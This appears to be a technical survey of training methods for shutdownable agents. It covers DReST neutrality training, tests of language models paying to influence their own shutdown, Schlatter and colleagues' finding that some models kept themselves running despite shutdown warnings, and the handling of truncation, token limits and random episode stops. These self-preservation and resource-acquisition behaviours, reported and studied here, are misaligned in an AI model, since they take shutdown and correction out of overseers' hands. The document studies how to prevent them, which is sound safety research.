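Neutrality leads to accepting shutdown only if, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that is better at some episode length and no worse at any other. This assumption is plausible if resisting takes effort that the agent could have spent on its task. It would fail if the agent could prolong an episode without doing worse at its task, because neutrality only rules out sacrificing task performance to change the episode's length.

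A neutral agent keeps working instead of doing maintenance, even though maintenance has the higher expected total. The four maintenance steps earn no reward, so they reduce the agent's return at every possible episode length, and their only benefit is to make long episodes more likely. Neutrality does not settle whether the agent should build an ordinary tool. With a set-up length of 15 and a gain of 2, building is better in episodes of 23 steps or more and worse in shorter ones, so neither option is at least as good as the other at every length. An agent could therefore be completely neutral about shutdown and still acquire resources that make each remaining step more productive.

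### A reward for varying the episode length

The training method for POST is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row. Thornley and colleagues call each run a mini-episode and the whole series a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/ℓ) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series in which the agent chose the current length, ℓ is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected at the current length.

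Dividing by m gives a perfect short run the same basic reward as a perfect long one. The power of λ then lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen often and raises it for one it has chosen rarely. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first choice in the second mini-episode multiplies the reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. Over 64 mini-episodes, an agent that collected everything available would earn a total of about 18.8 if it always chose the same length, and 66.9 on average if it chose between the lengths with equal probability.

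The agent can't alternate between lengths, because every mini-episode looks the same to it and it has no record of earlier ones. It does best by choosing lengths at random and collecting as much as possible at whichever length it picks. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of at least two mini-episodes, every policy that maximizes expected return does both.

DReST differs from a discount factor γ because its power of λ depends on how often the agent has chosen a length before, not on delay within a mini-episode. A designer can still use γ to make the agent finish tasks sooner, and Thornley and colleagues set γ to 0.95 alongside a λ of 0.9. But discounting alone doesn't remove the preference for longer episodes. At γ = 0.5, an agent earning 1 per step gets 1.99 from eight steps and 1.88 from four, so it would choose eight every time.

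Their main test used a small grid where an episode lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button. They measured two quantities:

- The neutrality score is the randomness of the agent's choice of length in bits, so a fifty-fifty choice between two lengths scores 1 and a certain choice scores 0.
- The usefulness score is the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

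Agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, scoring 0.20 on neutrality and 0.94 on usefulness. DReST agents scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness.

In more complex tasks, the designer may not know m, the largest reward possible at each episode length. To test whether this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

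### Tests on neural networks and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied DReST to larger systems. In one experiment, they used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many different grids, then tested them on new ones. The default agents received an ordinary reward for coins.

| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
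|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, default | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The DReST agents' usefulness scores were 11% higher with PPO and 17% higher with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting randomly kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids, which is consistent with the default agents doing better on those grids. Usefulness is measured relative to the chosen episode length, so an agent can score perfectly while often choosing a short episode with little to collect. The higher scores therefore don't show that DReST agents collected more coins.

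The second experiment used four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each of 2,048 training prompts described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and let the model choose when it would be shut down. Most prompts also offered better and worse work at each shutdown time. The DReST reward favoured choosing at random between the better options. For comparison, Cullen and colleagues trained default models on the same prompts with a reward proportional to the work's score.

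They then tested whether this training carried over to gambles. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, when it would score 9. The model can write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but writing it lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its expected score should write it, but a neutral model should not, because the script lowers the score at both shutdown times.

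| Model | Neutrality score, default | Neutrality score, DReST | Paid to influence shutdown, default | Paid to influence shutdown, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% |

Usefulness scores stayed at 0.99 or above. DReST lowered the share of answers that paid to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, in the direction the theory predicts. But the models still paid in about two-thirds of answers or more, while a fully neutral model would never pay. In a follow-up test where paying raised the expected score only slightly, the share fell by 17 to 27 points, and it dropped below half for Qwen and Granite.

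A model that had only become more random would also accept worse work to influence shutdown less often, since its answers would drift towards fifty-fifty. But randomness alone can't move the share of such answers from well above 50% to below it. Qwen's share fell from 71% to 45% in the follow-up test, while Granite's fell from 76% to 48%, which is less decisive. The DReST models also still chose to influence shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work at one or both shutdown times and made it worse at neither. The comparison with randomness is incomplete, though, because making Qwen's sampling more random never produced answers as varied as those from DReST.

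These figures come from a correction in October 2026. The earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported much stronger results for two smaller models. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other, and both had almost perfect neutrality scores. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of the results. Language models can favour an option because of its position in a list, so if the option to leave shutdown alone always comes first, a model that tends to pick the first option will look neutral.

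The corrected experiments used larger models that reasoned before answering. They randomised the order of options in training and presented each two-option test question in both orders. The DReST models chose lengths almost as randomly when the options stayed in the same order, so position doesn't explain the new scores. Comparing the old and new scores doesn't show how large the correction was, because the models and the method of measurement also changed. Both versions tested written choices about imagined shutdowns, which is very different from testing an agent that could actually delay one.

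### Is neutrality worth its cost?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether this training is needed and whether its drawbacks are acceptable. He first challenges a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can protect its off button, press it or leave it alone. Under the theorem's six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it would get by continuing will reliably protect the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

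Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A shutdown request could likewise change an agent's choice, either because it signals that continuing is dangerous or because the agent cares about doing what people ask. Thorstad also disputes the assumptions behind the theorem on trained agents in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023).

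The objection is strong for agents whose reward reflects what people want. It is weaker for an agent that earns 1 per step whatever its supervisor asks, because a request to stop doesn't reduce the reward from continuing. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup for when agents have learned the wrong goals, and such agents are the least likely to treat a request as a reason to stop. In reply to a similar point, Thorstad argues that an agent can fail to do everything people want and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

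He also considers the experimental evidence for shutdown resistance too thin. In the study he discusses in most detail, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models kept themselves running in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Separately, a DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. On this evidence, much of the behaviour came from models trying to finish an assigned task under unclear instructions. That is still consistent with an incentive to prolong the episode, since a task that rewards each solved problem also rewards staying on to solve more.

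Thorstad's other main objection is that POST training carries a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. In his example, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Adding coins to the longer episode can make the absolute loss as large as we like, but an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths can't lose more than half of what the ordinary agent collects.

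He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you would be better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail, but it ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent compares its options at each possible episode length and ignores how its choice affects the length. The comparison is fair, but ignoring this effect is the intended safeguard, because an agent that counted the benefits of a longer episode would have a reason to use resources to lengthen it.

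Thornley and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They want the agent to choose randomly between lengths when it knows exactly how long each option will last, which happens mainly in training. In deployment, lengths are uncertain, and they expect the agent to pursue its task normally without giving anything up to change when the episode ends. The loss is then smaller, but it doesn't disappear. A neutral model gives up 0.4 points of expected score in the summary-writing prompt, and a neutral agent gives up 0.4 of a possible 20.4 in the maintenance example. The loss would be much larger in a task where a little upkeep prevented most breakdowns.

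Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score doesn't measure this drawback, and they plan to test how well neutral agents perform overall. A designer might reduce the drawback by separating upkeep from shutdown. If a broken robot goes to a repair shop and then continues the same episode, it loses time, so even a neutral agent has a reason to prevent breakdowns.

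## How learning algorithms treat the end of an episode

Random stops shorten an agent's horizon only if the learning algorithm counts the reward after a stop as zero. If the algorithm instead estimates the reward that would have followed, the same stops leave the horizon unchanged. The two methods differ in one term of the update rule, which programmers have often got wrong without noticing. Training a language model involves a similar decision about how to treat responses that reach a length limit.

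### Two targets for the same stop

Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target. If the agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, the target on an ordinary step is

r + γV(s′).

Using V(s′) in place of rewards the agent hasn't yet collected is known as bootstrapping. On the last step of an episode, the target depends on how the algorithm classifies the ending:

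- For a termination, the target is r.
- For a truncation, the target is r + γV(s′), as on any other step.

Suppose a task has a single state, a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5% chance of stopping after each step. If a stop counts as termination, the average target is 0.95 × (1 + 0.99V) + 0.05 × 1, or 1 + 0.9405V, and the estimate settles at 16.8. If it counts as truncation, every target is 1 + 0.99V and the estimate settles at 100. The same episodes can produce either estimate. When the current estimate is 50, the average target is 48.0 under termination, which lowers the estimate, and 50.5 under truncation, which raises it.

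The random stops raise the break-even gain for a 15-step tool only under the termination rule, from 0.16 to the 1.51 given earlier. Without discounting, the termination rule gives a value of 20, but the truncation rule gives V = 1 + V, which has no solution, so the value estimate keeps growing.

Bootstrapping at a stop also removes the agent's incentive to avoid it, because the algorithm credits the agent with the value of continuing. Utility indifference does much the same by adding a reward when the episode ends. A programmer who records an operator's shutdowns as truncations may therefore train an agent that gains nothing by preventing them, even if the programmer was thinking only about data collection.

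The right rule depends on what the stop represents. A breakdown that a robot will also face in use should count as termination, while a stop that only lets the programmer restart the simulator from a different state should count as truncation. Algorithms that learn from complete returns and keep no value estimates treat every stop as a termination unless the programmer adds an estimate of the missing reward.

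### Time limits that the agent can't see

Pardo and colleagues introduced bootstrapping at time limits, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. They recommend it when a limit exists only to help training, for example by restarting the agent in more varied situations. When the limit is part of the task, they recommend treating it as a termination and including the remaining time in the agent's input, which they call time-awareness. They say bootstrapping is also valid for any other early stop that isn't part of the task, which would include a random one.

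Common practice at the time did neither, which can make a fixed limit act like a random ending. In the single-state task with a 20-step limit, one transition in 20 is the last, and the agent's input doesn't distinguish it from the others. The estimate therefore settles at 16.8, as it does with a 5% hazard. With a 1,000-step limit it settles at 91, so the error matters much less.

In a task with more states, the apparent hazard also depends on the agent's policy. Pardo and colleagues point out that if an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, that state appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode. If the agent always leaves immediately, the chance appears to be zero.

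In their grid example, episodes last three steps and rewards of 50 and 20 sit in opposite corners. A standard agent learned values as though each move had a one-in-three chance of being the last. It valued a cell two moves from the 50 at about 31, even when only one step was left. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to get there. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learned to head for the 50 from every cell, which is the best policy if the task has no time limit.

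Bootstrapping also helped in larger simulations. Pardo and colleagues trained hopping and walking robots in episodes of at most 300 steps, then tested them for up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped at the time limit performed much better than the standard ones. With bootstrapping, the hopping robot learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even when it was trained in 200-step episodes. In another task, the agent controlled a ball and earned a reward of 1 each time it pushed a cube to a target, and a new target then appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, which was usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

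One study compared agents that could observe the remaining time with agents that could not, on 19 simulated control problems where the time limit was part of the task. Observing the time improved results on several of them. Agents without this information often kept up at first but then stopped improving, because as they got better they reached the time limit more often and so received more conflicting training targets. Without discounting, their training often broke down completely.

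A hidden time limit also causes problems for algorithms that store past transitions and reuse them for learning. As the agent's behaviour changes, it reaches the limit in different states, so the stored endings become misleading. In one grid task, performance fell quickly as the store grew, but bootstrapping at the limit almost removed the effect. A constant random hazard shouldn't cause this problem, because the chance of ending after a given transition never changes.

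### Separate signals in Gymnasium

Gymnasium is a widely used library that provides a standard interface between environments and learning algorithms. In its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, environments returned a single "done" flag whenever an episode ended. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, extra information about time limits was available, but most users ignored it and treated every ending as a termination. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a popular algorithm, and found that only one handled time limits correctly.

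Since version 0.26, environments have returned two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list version 1.3.0, from April 2026, and have assumed since version 1.0 that all environments use this interface. The episode ends if either flag is true, but only "terminated" enters the target:

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(next state).

The incorrect version has "done" in place of "terminated", so the value after a time limit becomes zero.

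Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent can cross the line in a way that would cause a crash just afterwards. If it counts as truncation, the agent should drive as though the race will continue, which is somewhat slower but safer.

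Towers and colleagues describe termination as depending on the state and truncation as depending on time. A random stop fits neither description well. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* offers a more useful test, which is whether the ending is part of the task's definition. A programmer who adds a 5% chance of stopping to the single-state task can set either flag. A correct algorithm will learn a value of 16.8 if the stop is flagged as termination, or 100 if it is flagged as truncation.

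The foundation also gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. This makes sense if the boundary is only the edge of the laboratory. If there is danger beyond it, bootstrapping is a poor choice because it credits the agent with future reward as though it had continued safely.

Separate flags don't guarantee a correct update. The release notes mention that programs running many environments at once often saved time by assuming that episodes only terminate and skipping the calculation of the final state's value. A simple check is to run the single-state task with truncations and see whether the learned value approaches 100.

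### Responses that reach the token limit

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, an episode is often a single response and each token is a step. The reward usually comes at the end, and training software cuts off responses that exceed a maximum length.

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the model learns to produce more responses like the above-average ones. GRPO has no value estimates, so it cannot bootstrap from an unfinished response, and the developer has to decide how to score it.

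Suppose a model can answer briefly or reason at length. Its short answers always fit within the limit and are right 60% of the time. When it reasons at length, half its responses hit the limit, and 80% of the completed ones are right. If the software makes the model answer at the limit, that answer is right half the time. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0.

| Treatment of cut-off responses | Average score, short answers | Average score, long answers |
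|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Require an answer and grade it | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Leave out of the average | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Giving cut-off responses a score of zero penalises length, because longer responses are more likely to hit the limit. Grading the unfinished response penalises length less if partial work can earn credit. A maths response with no final answer would still score zero. If the software leaves out cut-off responses, the limit imposes no penalty.

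When episodes stop at random, leaving out unfinished attempts would cancel the effect on preparation. Preparing would then be worthwhile if it raised the success rate at all, however many steps it took.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes two alternatives to the usual penalty for cut-off responses. "Overlong filtering" removes these responses from the update, so that the model isn't penalised for sound reasoning that ran out of space. "Soft overlong punishment" applies no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then raises it steadily to 1 point at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally scores 1, so one with 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. The penalty discourages long answers even when the model finishes them.

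With filtering, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%. The soft penalty, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%. The techniques were added one after another, so these figures don't show how much each would have helped by itself.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit of filtering depends on how tight the limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared filtering with a penalty at four stages of training:

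| Token limit | Better treatment of cut-off responses |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Filtering, by a notable margin |
| 16,000 | Filtering, by less |
| 24,000 | About equal |
| 32,000 | Penalty |

At the start of the first stage, about 30% of responses exceeded the limit, so a penalty would have punished a lot of useful reasoning. In the last stage, the penalty shortened responses and raised scores by 1.2 points on the 2024 AIME, which is close to the noise in that measurement, and by 2.9 points on the newer of two sets of coding problems. The model trained with the penalty also still scored higher when allowed up to 64,000 tokens in testing.

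*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) likewise found that filtering helped considerably with a limit of 8,000 tokens but only slightly with a limit of 20,000. At the higher limit, many cut-off responses were repetitive text that showed no sign of ending. Filtering made responses longer at 20,000 tokens but shorter at 8,000. It can shorten responses without penalising cut-off ones because only responses that fit within the limit can provide positive examples.

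*rStar2-Agent* (2025) found no benefit from filtering out overlong responses and kept the negative reward for them. It noted that many of these responses were repetitive. The length limit alone doesn't explain all these results, since *DAPO* reported a clear improvement from filtering at about 20,000 tokens. The studies also used different models and training data.

Filtering is riskier when the algorithm also learns a value estimate. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO, which compares each response's reward with a prediction from a second network, the critic. If the software removes cut-off responses from both the policy's and the critic's updates, the critic learns the average reward of completed responses only. The paper shows that, with an accurate critic, the policy then maximises its average reward on completed responses and has no direct incentive to finish.

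The experiments trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. With unfinished responses filtered out of both the policy's and the critic's updates, the reward for completed responses rose, but almost every response eventually hit the limit and the overall reward stayed low. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's updates worked best, because it kept unfinished responses in the critic's average and so restored some incentive to finish, but the reward still dropped suddenly near step 160. The comparison helps explain the mechanism, though the main experiments used only one run per method.

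Filtering out a response is different from bootstrapping. With bootstrapping, an accurate estimate would give an endless loop a low value, because more tokens wouldn't help it. Filtering excludes the loop, so the model never receives a negative signal for producing it.

Developers can also make the model answer when it reaches the limit. During training, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, stopped a model's reasoning after about 1,000 tokens and gave it another 1,000 to write a solution, which they graded. Early reasoning therefore had some value even if the model never finished reasoning. In tests without these budgets, the trained models still used over 30% fewer tokens on average. Accuracy on one coding benchmark hardly changed, but the maths model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 41% to 35%.

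Other developers penalise length on purpose. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to answers that are both correct and within a set length, and 0 to all others.

### Noisy returns and rare long episodes

Random termination also makes learning noisier than discounting does. For a steady reward of 1 per step, the discounted return at γ = 0.95 is always 20. If each episode instead has a 5% chance of ending after each step, the total reward also averages 20, but its variance is 0.95/0.05², or 380, which gives a standard deviation of 19.5. An average over 100 episodes would typically be off by about 2, and reducing that error to 0.5 would take about 1,500 episodes.

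This matters most for investments with a long delay. If a tool takes 60 steps to build, only 4.6% of episodes last long enough for the agent to use it. Suppose the tool raises income from 1 to 26 per step. Building it is then the better policy, with an expected total of 24 compared with 20 for ordinary work.

In an endless discounted run, one trial of each policy would be enough to show the difference. Under random stops, the builder earns nothing in about 95% of episodes and an average of 520 in the others, so its total reward per episode has a standard deviation of about 154. Measuring the 4-point advantage with a standard error of 2 points would take about 6,000 episodes of each policy. If the agent built the tool in every episode of a batch of 16, there would be a 47% chance that it earned no reward in any of them.

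The agent must also keep building the tool long enough to discover the reward. Exploration can interrupt this work at any step, as random termination can. If an exploring agent has a 5% chance of abandoning the tool at each step, it finishes in only 0.2% of episodes.

Some algorithms also reduce the influence of a rare large payoff. Suppose GRPO compares eight episodes of building with eight of ordinary work. In 69% of such groups, no episode completes the building, so all eight building episodes score below average. When one completes it, dividing by the group's standard deviation limits that episode's adjusted score to 3.9, however much it earned. Across many groups, the resulting updates favour ordinary work, even though building has the higher expected total reward.

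A critic that learns from complete returns has a related problem. Zhou and colleagues show that the average squared size of its updates has two parts, which come from its prediction error and the variance of the returns. If the critic predicts 18 for ordinary work when the true value is 20, the squared error is 4 and the variance is 380, so almost all of the average squared size comes from noise. They give less weight to prompts with more variable returns and limit the size of each update. This makes training more stable, although limiting updates could weaken the signal from a rare success.

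Bootstrapping from the next step reduces the noise. Once the estimate for ordinary work is correct, the one-step target is 21 if the episode continues and 1 if it terminates, with a standard deviation of 4.4 instead of 19.5. Bootstrapping also lets the algorithm combine information from different episodes. If the agent learns in one episode that a finished tool is valuable, later updates can pass that value back to a nearly finished tool, even in episodes that end before the agent uses the tool.

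The estimates still need data from late in the set-up. With a 5% hazard, only 4.6% of all training steps come after the sixtieth step of an episode, and 0.6% after the hundredth. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state when short episodes would otherwise leave parts of a task unexplored. If an episode begins with 50 of the 60 building steps already done, the agent has a 60% chance of finishing the tool.

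## Random time limits as a training design

A designer can impose random time limits either to make long set-ups less worthwhile or to get useful results from an agent sooner. What the agent learns depends on the distribution of episode lengths, whether the average length or the cap stays fixed, whether the agent knows the limit, whether unfinished work earns credit, and whether the agent can influence the stop. The calculations here assume that the agent is trained as if no reward follows a stop.

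### Setting the limit

A constant hazard is the simplest distribution, but it cuts off many short tasks as well as long ones. A guaranteed minimum length avoids cutting off the short ones. For example, if every episode lasts at least 11 steps and has a 10% chance of ending after step 11 and after each later step, the mean length is 20 steps, the same as with a 5% hazard from the start. The table compares several distributions with that mean, counting a task as finished if the episode reaches the task's last step.

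| Episode length (mean 20) | Break-even gain, 15-step tool | 10-step tasks finished | 30-step tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 steps | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| At least 11 steps, then a 10% hazard | 2.39 | 100% | 14% |
| Uniform, 1 to 39 steps | 1.6 | 77% | 26% |
| Constant 5% hazard | 1.16 | 63% | 23% |

The guaranteed minimum protects short tasks from interruption, and the 15-step tool must produce a larger gain to be worthwhile than under the constant hazard. This design suits a designer whose ordinary tasks are short and who wants to discourage long set-ups. Its weakness is that an agent able to count steps can start an episode with any set-up of up to ten steps without risking an interruption.

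A designer who wants the agent to invest less early on should add a random chance of termination at each step and keep any existing cap on episode length, since replacing the cap would make long set-ups more worthwhile. With a 5% chance of termination per step and a 20-step cap, episodes are shorter on average than with the cap alone, so training needs about 56% more of them to collect the same amount of data.

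If the agent knows the limit, it can still invest in long episodes, so the designer should also hide it.

Under a random time limit, giving credit for unfinished work reduces the penalty on long tasks but increases the penalty on preparation. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, the agent can first spend 5 steps preparing to cut the job to 10, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode. If only a finished job counts, preparing raises the chance of success from 38% to 49%. If the score is the share of the job done when the episode ends, preparing lowers the average score from 0.64 to 0.62, because an episode that ends during preparation scores zero.

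Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) used a partial score in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*. They interrupted language models at fixed points during trip planning, asked for an itinerary, and measured the share of the traveller's requirements it met. With standard prompting, Grok-3 met 67% of requirements on average across the cut-offs and 75% at the largest budget. On competition maths problems, where only the exact answer counted, its accuracy averaged 11% across the cut-offs and reached 24% at the largest budget. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in scoring, but an interruption clearly lowers the score less when most of the credit comes early.

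A partial score can also undo the limit's effect if it gives credit for the investment itself. An agent that earns points for obtaining a password or setting up a server keeps them even if the episode then ends. Ma and colleagues avoid this in ProCredit by running a task's acceptance tests after every turn and rewarding only changes in the share of tests passed. In their alarm example, disabling the right alarm earns a reward, but reading the list of alarms earns none of its own.

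Finally, the agent should have no influence over when the episode stops. A designer can draw the limit before the episode starts and keep it outside the agent's environment. The unit of the limit also matters, because a limit on tool calls gives the agent a reason to pack more work into each call. The designer also has to reset the environment fully between episodes. If a file, account or running program carries over, an investment made in one episode can bring rewards in the next, which weakens the limit.

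### Choosing a hazard, and what it costs

Under the break-even rule, the hazard needed to discourage 50-step set-ups in a task with no cap depends on the value of the tool the designer is worried about.

| Effect of the tool on reward per step | Hazard needed | Mean length (steps) | 20-step tasks finished | 100-step tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 1.4% | 73 | 77% | 25% |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 4.5% | 22 | 42% | 1% |
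| Multiplies it by 100 | 8.8% | 11 | 17% | 0.01% |

A hazard's effect depends only on delay, so it affects a legitimate task as much as an unwanted set-up of the same length. At the first hazard in the table, termination cuts off half of all 50-step set-ups before their reward and half of all 51-step tasks before their last step. No hazard below 100% discourages every tool, because a large enough gain can always outweigh the risk.

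Interruptions can change the agent's behaviour when a quicker, poorer option exists. Suppose a careful report takes 100 steps and scores 1, a superficial one takes 20 steps and scores 0.5, and submitting either ends the episode. With a 1.4% chance of interruption at each step, the careful report averages 0.25 and the superficial one 0.38, so training favours the superficial report. If the careful report were the only option, working on it would still be the best policy.

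By contrast, a random limit hardly discourages quick acquisitions. Even with a 4.5% chance of termination at each step, a one-step set-up needs a gain of only 4.7% to break even. If an agent can copy a password in one step and use it for the rest of the episode, a random limit gives it almost no reason not to.

If a designer tries to protect long tasks by using a high hazard in only some episodes, an agent that can't tell the two kinds of episode apart can wait to see whether the episode lasts before it invests. Setting a lower hazard for recognisably long tasks avoids this, but it discourages long set-ups less in those tasks.

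### Random stopping in experiments with people

Economists had the reverse problem: their theory described endless games with discounting, and they needed a version that people could play in a few hours. *Equilibrium Behavior and Repeated Play of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Roth and Murnighan, 1978) replaced the discount factor with a random ending, which became the standard method.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In a repeated game, cooperation can be an investment. If the partner will respond to any defection by defecting from then on, cooperating gives up 2 now and gains 2 in every later round. If the game ends with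 probability p after each round, the expected number of later rounds is (1 − p)/p, so cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half.

A known final round removes this incentive. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. In the tool problem, a one-step set-up needs the same gain to break even whether the end is fixed or random, as long as the average length is equal. In the repeated game, even a one-round sacrifice is more attractive under the random end, because its payoff depends on the other player, who would also know when a fixed-length game will stop.

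Dal Bó tested this comparison in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). In some sessions, the game continued after each round with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the others, it lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the average lengths at those probabilities. In the longer games, people cooperated more under the random ending than under the fixed one, and cooperation in the fixed games fell towards the last round. This is evidence that a random ending can encourage early sacrifice more than a fixed ending with the same average length.

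Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared four ways of implementing discounting:

- The standard method ends the game with a fixed probability after each round.
- Block random termination has people play a whole block of rounds before they learn whether the game ended during it, and only the rounds up to the ending count.
- A third method shrinks the payments over a set number of rounds, then continues with random termination.
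- A fourth shrinks the payments in the same way, but finishes with a different game, in which players gain by coordinating their choices.

Although the four methods represent the same discount factor in theory, only those with random termination produced behaviour consistent with players weighing future rounds. The standard method produced the most cooperation. The players knew the rules from the instructions, while a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn the hazard's effects from reward.

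Block random termination suggests running every training episode to a cap, then counting only the rewards before a randomly drawn stopping point. Software can also average over all possible stopping points by weighting each reward by the chance of reaching it. For an agent that earns 1 per step with a 5% chance of stopping at each step, this weighting gives a total of 20 in every episode with a 200-step cap, which removes the noise from random stopping. The software must simulate about ten times as many steps per episode, but it gets data from late steps that randomly stopped episodes would rarely reach.

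### Random thinking budgets in AnytimeReasoner

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train language models by averaging over stopping points in this way. They designed their method, AnytimeReasoner, for services that may need to interrupt a model's reasoning when demand is high. The model doesn't know its budget in advance. For each question, training works as follows:

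1. The designer sets a prior, which assigns probabilities to budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 reasoning tokens. A uniform prior gives each budget 25%, while a linear prior gives them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.
2. The model makes eight attempts, reasoning for up to 8,000 tokens in each.
3. The software truncates each attempt at every budget, closes the reasoning and prompts for a final answer. The model writes four short answers from each truncated version.
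4. An automatic checker marks the answers, and the share that are correct becomes the score at that budget. The attempt's total is the average of its four scores, weighted by the prior.
5. Each reasoning token gets credit only for scores at budgets that include it.

Suppose an attempt reaches the right answer at 5,000 tokens and every later summary contains it. With the uniform prior, the attempt scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 at the four budgets. Each token up to the 6,000th gets a credit of 0.5, and each later token gets 0.25. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so it can't distinguish the reasoning that produced the answer from the text that followed.

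The prior acts as a survival function. If the model always finds its answer between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns a total of 0.75 under the uniform prior. If it reasons for another 2,000 tokens first, a correct answer earns 0.5, so the extra reasoning has to raise the success rate by a factor of 1.5 to break even, for example from 50% to 75%. Under the linear prior, the factor is 0.9/0.7, or 1.29.

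To reduce noise, the algorithm subtracts a prediction from each token's credit. Early in the reasoning, the prediction relies mostly on the average credit at the same point across the eight attempts. Later, it relies more on the attempt's own earlier scores, because reasoning that already contains the answer will probably still contain it after more tokens.

Qi and colleagues use the term "summary policy" for how the model turns its reasoning into an answer. They train it separately from the reasoning, although the same model typically does both. When training it, they give all four budgets equal weight, whichever prior they use for the reasoning. Otherwise, a prior that favoured long budgets would give the model little practice at answering from unfinished reasoning.

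In the main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 maths problems and tested it on five maths benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks, first with the full budget and then averaged over 32 evenly spaced budgets.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over 32 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
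| AnytimeReasoner, full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, linear prior | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, uniform prior | 52.5% | 46.0% |

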